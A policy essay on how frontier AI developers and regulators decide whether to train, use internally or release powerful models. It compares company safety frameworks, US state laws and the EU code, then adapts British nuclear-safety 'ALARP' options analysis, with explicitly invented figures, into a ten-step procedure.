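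In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold to a real model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking skills in Astra, which it had not yet released. By 19 August it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The threshold may not have caused the pause by itself, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for urgency. The company also began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

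Meta has made the clearest promise about training. In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. But Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own had not reached the threshold.

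Google DeepMind's framework, which reached version 3.0 in 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. Of the twelve companies with published policies, METR lists eight, including Google DeepMind, that have conditions for halting development. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, including Amazon and xAI, which have none for halting development. Google's framework also has measures for internal use of models that might undermine human control, but Delaney and colleagues describe these as illustrative, which makes them closer to an intention than a commitment.

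All four companies decide for themselves when a model has crossed their thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls this "chilling" in Google's case. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a revision might reach the critical level within months. In response, it sped up its work on mitigations. Google's disclosure gave outsiders advance warning of the problem, but they had no say in what counted as critical or how Google had to respond.

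### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are nearly identical. California requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, which can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A regulator can enforce a promise to halt training under certain conditions much more easily than a promise to consider halting, so the laws give developers a reason to word their commitments cautiously.

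A company's best-known safety policy may also not be the document that binds it. Anthropic writes that it handles SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance frameworks. Besides its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses terms from both the European and the Californian rules. It states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle", which is much weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*'s requirement for safeguards during development.

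Both state laws explicitly cover internal use. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also review its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". Regulators must receive confidential summaries of its internal risk assessments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that neither law defines "extensively". Daily use by a hundred engineers might qualify, or the duty to review safeguards might start only when the company depends on the model's work.

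The paper describes the summaries as quarterly, but the statute that Delaney and colleagues quote requires developers to report "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The other passages they quote support the paper's account of the internal-use duties.

Even a strict three-month schedule would suit a finished product better than an internal model. A company could assess a model in January, then spend February retraining it on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model might be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification. The regulator would eventually receive a summary, but not the underlying test data.

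Developers must also report serious incidents and state whether internal use was involved. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These rules help with investigating an accident, but give regulators little information about ordinary internal use beforehand. California also protects employees whose job includes managing such risks if they raise concerns about them. New York has no equivalent protection, but developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Registration identifies the developers to the regulator, but not the models they are using.

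Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the auditors look at internal use, they could check claims that regulators in California and New York mostly have to trust.

### The European code

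The European Union's code of practice covers more of a model's life. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout development and use. Under Measure 4.2, they also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, so the code can require a halt at any stage. However, Measure 4.1 lets signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for what is acceptable, so a halt still depends on the company's judgement. The code binds only its signatories, although other developers must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

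Researchers disagree about whether the Act itself covers a purely internal model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that it usually does. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", and a recital treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as if it were on the market. The exemption for scientific research should not cover a company that uses AI to build its next commercial product. Delaney and colleagues are less sure, because the Act does not explicitly state that internal use is covered. Their caution seems right until a court or regulator settles the point, because a recital guides interpretation and is a weak basis for a major duty.

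European regulators also learn more about a model if the company releases it. The code requires the company to give them a detailed report when it places the model on the market, including how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models. For a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

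### Duties to report and powers to forbid

The table separates what developers must assess or disclose from what somebody outside the company can stop.

| Stage | Company rules | Legal duties and the EU code | Outside power to forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting training | Anthropic delays in two situations that depend on rivals | New York: register first. EU code: find the risk acceptable | None in the California or New York law |
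| Continuing training | OpenAI requires safeguards at Critical; Meta stops if it cannot mitigate a critical risk; Anthropic as above | EU code: keep assessing, and continue only if the risk is acceptable | None in the California or New York law |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic reviews the model first and publishes an analysis if it poses significantly greater risks | California and New York: review safeguards before "extensive" use and send confidential summaries | None in the California or New York law |
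| Restricted access | OpenAI holds back a High model until it has reduced the risk | California and New York: publish a transparency report first | US export controls; European Commission |
| General release | As for restricted access, with safeguards suited to the public | The same, and a detailed report under the EU code | US export controls; European Commission |

The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so giving a model to one business partner triggers the public transparency report just as a general release does. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In June, the US government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time it had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic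 Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government's request two weeks later for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 also concerned outside users.

A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the same gap. It would require developers to take part in government evaluations and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused could not deploy their models, but the bill defines deployment as releasing a model outside the developer's custody. A company could use a model internally for years without facing that penalty. Officials might not know to ask for the weights unless an employee told them the model existed.

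### Amodei's proposal to block training and internal use

Amodei has moved towards closing this gap. In June 2026, he argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By the end of November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he wanted the government to be able to "block both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This would add a government power to the three rows of the table where the state laws have none.

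To use such a power well, a government needs to know what companies are doing. The risk assessments in Amodei's outline would therefore cover the start of training as well as internal deployment. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safety practices worked as described. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states could require more in most areas.

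Lifland replies that contested judgements look unavoidable even with the well-defined process Amodei wants, because no one can currently assess the risks well. He still supports the power because he would rather have the government make these judgements than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Anthropic's policy supports Lifland's view that this is difficult. The company writes that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. Before training, officials would have only forecasts. A formal process can give a company written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal, but it can't make the evidence clear enough for everyone to agree.

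Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty. They point to food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the only judges of whether a product is safe. Agreeing on a threshold before it affects a particular model would make it harder to favour one company. Someone would still have to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic found difficult with Mythos 5.2 even after testing it. The proposal itself also raises concerns about favouritism, since Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would lock in its own dominance.

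### The incentive to keep a model inside

California requires a developer to publish a transparency report if it gives a model that is very good at hacking to a few security firms, but if it keeps the model for its own researchers, it must send the regulator a confidential summary. Withholding the model therefore avoids much of the outside scrutiny, even though thieves could still steal the weights from the developer's servers and its staff may be using the model to build a successor. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so rules that apply at release would never have required a public report on it.

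*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that companies may keep the most capable systems internal for this reason. Regulation alone is probably only a weak motive to do so, because writing a report costs very little compared with the revenue from a frontier model. Regulation should have a stronger effect when a company already has a commercial reason to keep a model to itself, such as staying ahead in AI research.

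Rules that block only release also reduce what a company loses by failing a safety review. A company that cannot show that a model is safe for customers loses the sales, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments. It therefore has less reason to fix the model, and the model's successor may inherit its faults. Anthropic's policy preserves some scrutiny, since its risk reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks, including at a minimum any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the company decides which other models meet that description, and it can change the policy. In July it narrowed the threshold for automated research to exclude AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

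Lawmakers could instead base a developer's duties on how a model is used, whether inside or outside the company. A developer might have to meet the standards for a public release once its staff relied on a model for important work, gave it access to sensitive systems or ran it with fewer safeguards. This would target the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company to report honestly how it used the model. A limit on the total computing power used to run an unreviewed model would be easier to check and harder to evade. But it would also restrict some harmless models that do a lot of routine work, and miss a dangerous one that needs little computing power.

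Regulators could enforce either rule by refusing to let a company sell models until its internal use complied. That threat would work on a company that depends on sales, but not on one that has decided to keep its best models internal and can fund them another way. To detect violations at such a company, regulators would need people inside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and embedded evaluators at AI companies could do similar work if the law gave them access and required them to report what they found.

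## How an options analysis could rank the choices

A developer choosing between these options has to compare things as different as a stolen model, a year of lost sales and a rival's careless release. Engineers in other dangerous industries handle such choices with an options analysis. They list their options, judge them all on the same terms and record why they rejected the safer ones. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation calls this "optioneering" in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025). It considers the method particularly important when a risk is novel or complex, or when an industry has no established good practice, and all of these conditions apply to frontier AI.

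An analyst could rank the options by the hierarchy of controls, by the risk each leaves behind, or by the cost of each compared with the risk it removes. These methods can put different options first, even when applied to the same facts.

### Ranking by the hierarchy of controls

The hierarchy of controls ranks forgoing training first and training a narrower model second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains such rankings by noting that protection inherent in a product is likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed guards can fail. An analyst can rank options this way without estimating probabilities, which helps when nobody can estimate them well.

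But the hierarchy barely distinguishes between the remaining options. Restricted access, internal use only and a waiting period are all rules about who may use a model and when, so they count as administrative controls. The hierarchy also leaves out how large each risk is, what each measure costs and how rivals would respond. It would rank removing virology from the training data above monitoring the model's tests, even if nearly all the danger came from hacking.

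### Ranking by residual risk

The analyst could instead add up the harm that remains under each option and put the lowest total first. This distinguishes between the middle options, but it leaves out the benefits the developer and the public give up. Not training would always come first, unless the analyst also counted the harm from rivals' models.

Regulators therefore tend to use residual risk as a limit. ONR sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, using nine numerical targets. A new nuclear facility should at least stay out of the unacceptable category, and its operator must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. An operator that does everything reasonably practicable can still be left with an unacceptable risk.

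Frontier AI has no agreed limits of this kind, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies often apply their own thresholds without a safety margin. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. It is also unclear how to add up one model's risks, because fraud, a pandemic and discrimination have no natural common unit. A single score can look more precise than the evidence behind it. There is also no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

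### Ranking by cost against risk removed

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view for pipeline operators, expresses the test of gross disproportion as a formula. A company may refuse a safety measure when:

cost of the measure ÷ harm it removes > disproportion factor

If the factor is 3, a company has to accept a measure that costs twice as much as the harm it removes, but not one that costs four times as much.

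HSE has no algorithm for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazard sites, explains how to calculate the ratio. Inspectors divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divide the result by the value HSE puts on preventing one death, about £1 million. A measure that costs £12 million and prevents four deaths would have a ratio of 3. The factor is at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that are close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks on the edge of being unacceptable. Inspectors use their judgement for risks between these two levels.

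Costs include lost profit, but only the profit lost because of the measure. If a power station was going to shut down for maintenance anyway, ONR counts only the extra days of shutdown. By the same logic, a developer that delays a training run should count the progress it ultimately loses, not the value of the whole model. ONR also ignores whether a company can afford a measure. The Ministry of Defence (2019) counts lost defence capability as a cost, which is a precedent for counting what security firms lose when a developer withholds a model that could help them.

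This method covers both costs and risks, but it leaves out anything the analyst cannot price. It determines only which safety measures a company may refuse, so several acceptable options may remain. HSE and ONR both say that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole argument for a decision.

The test may also change. According to Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking what is proportionate instead of what is grossly disproportionate. The UK government responded in March 2026 with a plan to clarify the legal meaning of proportionality without reducing protection. By 30 September, some promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late, according to Wangmo (2026), in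 *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. A factor of 3 is a reasonable starting point for an AI developer, but it is not a settled standard.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. The incidents and security reviews of 2026 show that several of the risk channels are real, but they are not enough to derive figures like these.

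Suppose a developer measures harm and benefit in the same units. It expects a planned model to cause 10 units of harm through theft, 5 through training and testing, 15 through internal use, 5 through chosen users and 25 through the public. General release would bring a benefit of 100, restricted access 40, internal use alone 20, and no training 0. Adding a waiting period to any of these would reduce the benefit by 10, and would reduce the harm from internal use from 15 to 3.

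| Package | Harm (invented) | Benefit (invented) | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| General release with a waiting period | 48 | 90 | 42 |
| Restricted access | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Restricted access with a waiting period | 23 | 30 | 7 |
| Internal use only | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Internal use only with a waiting period | 18 | 10 | −8 |
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

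Ranking the options by residual risk puts not training first. A cost-benefit analysis, which subtracts harm from benefit, puts general release with a waiting period first. The hierarchy of controls also favours not training, but it could not show that restricted access with a waiting period is both safer and more useful than internal use without one. With these numbers, how staff use the model matters more than whether a few partners can also use it.

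Now suppose that the developer may refuse a safer package only if moving to it costs more than three times the harm it removes.

| Move (all numbers invented) | Benefit given up | Harm removed | Ratio | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release to restricted access | 60 | 25 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Restricted access to restricted access with a waiting period | 10 | 12 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Restricted access with a waiting period to no training | 30 | 23 | 1.3 | Yes |
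| Restricted access to internal use only | 20 | 5 | 4.0 | No |
| Restricted access to internal use only with a waiting period | 30 | 17 | 1.8 | Yes |

The first three moves take the developer from general release to not training at all. The test in effect counts each unit of harm three times, so it requires the third move even though restricted access with a waiting period does more good than harm.

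The decision depends heavily on the disproportion factor. Moving from general release with a waiting period to no training costs 90 to remove 48, a ratio of 1.9. The developer would therefore still have to forgo training if the factor were 2, but could choose general release with a waiting period if it were 1.5. If a reformed British law treated "proportionate" as a ratio close to 1, the developer could make a very different decision on the same invented numbers.

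### When a rival builds the model instead

Suppose that cancelling the model leads a rival to build one that does 10 units of harm. Moving from restricted access with a waiting period to no training then removes 13 units of harm instead of 23. The move costs 30, which is less than three times 13, so the test still requires it. If the rival's model does more than 13 units of harm, the move removes fewer than 10 and the developer may refuse it. If the rival's model does more than 23, not training would result in more harm than restricted access with a waiting period.

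British guidance might not let a company subtract a rival's harm. ONR excludes risks that an operator can neither control nor influence. HSE gives the example of a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk, which makes the neighbours safer but endangers the workers who change the drums. The company has to count that added danger, but only as far as it controls it. An AI developer has little control over its rivals, so under this rule it might still have to forgo training. Regulators have more freedom, since ONR can consider risks on another operator's site when it makes decisions.

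Rivals may build or release what one company holds back, which is called the replacement effect. If an analysis leaves this effect out, no company can use the others' carelessness as an excuse. But a company could then have to make a decision that makes the world less safe. An analyst should therefore show the result with and without the replacement effect.

### Why packages have to be compared whole

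Moving from restricted access to internal-only use fails the test, because it gives up 20 units of benefit to remove 5 units of harm. Combining that move with a waiting period passes, because together they give up 30 units of benefit to remove 17 units of harm. A developer that considered one change at a time would reject internal-only use and never examine the combination.

But the combination passes mainly because of the waiting period, which removes 12 of the 17 units at a loss of 10 of the 30. The developer could add a waiting period and keep its outside partners. Dropping the partners as well would remove the other 5 units at a loss of 20. A weak measure can therefore pass when an analyst bundles it with a strong one.

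HSE tells inspectors to judge all options and combinations against the same baseline, and not to accept a cheaper option that protects people less. If the baseline is restricted access, this guidance favours internal use with a waiting period over restricted access with one, even though the last step is poor value. The baseline also affects how much harm a rival's model can add before the developer may go ahead with training. The limit is 13 units if the baseline is restricted access with a waiting period, about 22 if it is restricted access alone and about 27 if it is general release. A company could therefore make the same model easier to justify by choosing a more modest plan as its baseline.

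To avoid this, the analyst can compare every package with every safer one, and keep a package only if no safer package passes the test against it. If rivals add no harm, only not training remains. If rivals add 14 units of harm, restricted access with a waiting period also remains. The test does not decide between those two, since it never requires a developer to take a risk. But restricted access with a waiting period looks better overall in that case, because its benefit exceeds its harm by 7 units, while not training leaves 14 units of harm and brings no benefit.

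### What the sum leaves out

The example gives each harm a single number, which hides how uncertain the numbers would be. If every harm were 40% lower, general release with a waiting period would pass the test, because moving to no training would then cost 90 to remove about 29 of harm. That would be a small error in industrial safety, where HSE notes that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when they use a calculation to argue against a safety measure.

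HSE inspectors apply the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the science is too uncertain to confidently rule out a measure on cost. The good reason can be past evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. The theft of a frontier model and an attack by AI agents during testing both seem to qualify. HSE then expects companies to take measures that look reasonable at first sight. This is a strong argument for better isolation or a waiting period, but a weaker one for forgoing training, because someone who expects a more dangerous rival to take over can also describe a plausible route to serious harm.

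Very unlikely catastrophes are another problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity appear infinite, and suggests ALARP as a way round this. ALARP helps as a qualitative judgement, but if analysts put an infinite harm into the formula, every precaution becomes compulsory, however little it reduces the risk. If a rival's model carried the same chance, they would also have to subtract one infinity from another, and the result is undefined.

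A very large finite number avoids this, but the answer then depends on a guess. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause 100,000 units of harm. A one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe adds 100 units, more than all five channels together, while a one in 100,000 chance adds only one. Nobody can tell from accident records which probability is closer to the truth, so the analyst should report this part of the risk separately rather than include it in a total.

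The total also doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. The 40 units of benefit from restricted access could go mostly to shareholders or mostly to people whose software becomes safer. The 25 units of harm could be spread thinly over millions of people or fall mainly on patients at a few hospitals with outdated computers. HSE assesses the risk to the people in greatest danger separately from the risk to society as a whole, and either can make a measure compulsory. British safety law also rests on the principle that those who create risks are responsible for managing them, so a developer should not treat harm to strangers as a normal part of making a profit.

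The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects companies to protect future generations as well as the present one. The Health and Safety Executive discounts later costs by 3.5% a year but, in effect, later health and safety benefits by only 1.5%. At those rates, 100 units of revenue ten years from now count as about 71 today, while 100 units of prevented harm count as about 86. Discounting both at the higher rate would give too little weight to harm that a stolen model might do years later.

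### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The example weights 10 units of harm from theft the same as 10 units of lost sales that the company could make up next year. But a developer can restart a cancelled training run and can't recall a stolen model. Restraint can also have permanent effects, for instance if a careful developer loses its lead and never regains it. When two packages score about the same, it makes sense to prefer the one that leaves more choices open.

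Keeping choices open doesn't justify accepting a high risk in the meantime. ONR doesn't generally accept short duration alone as a justification for extra risk. By that standard, a developer generally couldn't justify leaving a new model's weights on a poorly protected cluster just because they will be there for only a few weeks. ONR does accept a company putting a quick, partial measure in place while it prepares a better one. For example, a developer could immediately stop staff from using a model, then take another month to build a more secure cluster.

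A developer can also learn something by delaying training. Suppose that restricted access with a waiting period will cause either 5 or 41 units of harm, with equal probability, which averages to the 23 in the example. Suppose also that delaying training by six months would reveal which amount is correct, but would reduce the benefit from 30 to 25. These numbers are also invented. After the delay, the developer would train the model if the harm turned out to be 5 and cancel it if the harm was 41.

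| Plan (all numbers invented) | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Delay, then decide | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Never train | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying gives the best balance of benefit and harm. It also passes the test when compared with training now, since it gives up 17.5 units of benefit to remove 20.5 of harm. Moving from delay to never training would give up 12.5 units of benefit to remove 2.5 of harm, a ratio of 5, so the developer may refuse that move. Under the test, the developer had to forgo training only because the original list of options did not include a delay.

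This result depends on learning about the danger before training, which may be impossible for a model that goes beyond anything yet built. If only tests of the finished model can reveal the danger, the developer must first accept the 15 units of harm from theft, training and testing. The new information could then prevent at most 8 of the 23 units. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the developer uses the time for work that does not need the new model, such as testing its own security or studying a rival's model of similar ability.

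The same reasoning explains why a company might keep a trained model that nobody uses. In the example, such a model would cause 15 units of harm and bring no benefit, so not training would be better. But the company might need the model later, perhaps to find security flaws before a rival releases something similar. The analyst would have to estimate how likely the company is to need it and weigh that against the risk of theft for as long as the weights exist.

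### A procedure that starts with not training

ONR expects an options analysis to begin with the safest option. Its indicative process has nine steps, from defining the problem to recording the decision. An analyst at an AI company, or a regulator checking the company's work, could adapt it as follows:

1. **Describe the option of not training.** Explain what the developer would do with its staff and chips instead, and which existing models could do part of the planned model's work. Every other package then has to justify the harm it adds.
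2. **List the other packages.** Include a delay to training, a narrower model, testing without internal use, internal use, restricted access and general release. Combine each with measures such as a waiting period, stronger isolation or monitoring. Involve security staff and outsiders, because the team that wants to build the model may overlook the alternatives.
3. **Remove packages that break a fixed limit.** Set the limits before estimating any benefits, and decide whether one unacceptable channel is enough to reject a package.
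4. **Estimate the harm through each channel.** Give a range and name the evidence for it. Add a margin for improvements after testing, skills that the tests missed and safeguards that fail; the EU's code of practice asks for such a margin. Report catastrophic harm separately.
5. **Estimate what each package gives up.** Subtract any savings, and count only the time lost when a measure delays something. List the developer's losses separately from everybody else's.
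6. **Choose the disproportion factor.** Do this before seeing the results. For a serious risk to the public, HSE's rules of thumb point closer to 10 than to 3.
7. **Compare whole packages.** Test each one against every safer one, and reject it if a safer one passes. Then check whether a weak measure passed only because it was bundled with a strong one.
8. **Look for the numbers that change the answer.** Vary the harms, the factor and the replacement effect, including a version with no replacement at all. If the answer changes within the plausible range, report that instead of a firm ranking.
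9. **Ask what the developer could learn by waiting.** Say what evidence a delay would produce, whether the developer needs the model to get it, and what might be lost for good in the meantime. If the uncertainty remains large, take the precautions that look reasonable without waiting for a better calculation.
10. **Record the decision and when to review it.** Give the reason for rejecting each safer package, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Reopen the analysis after a security breach, an unexpected jump in capability or a rival's release. HSE allows companies to relax safety measures only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought. A developer that wants to move from restricted access to general release should likewise have new evidence that the model is safer than it had assumed.
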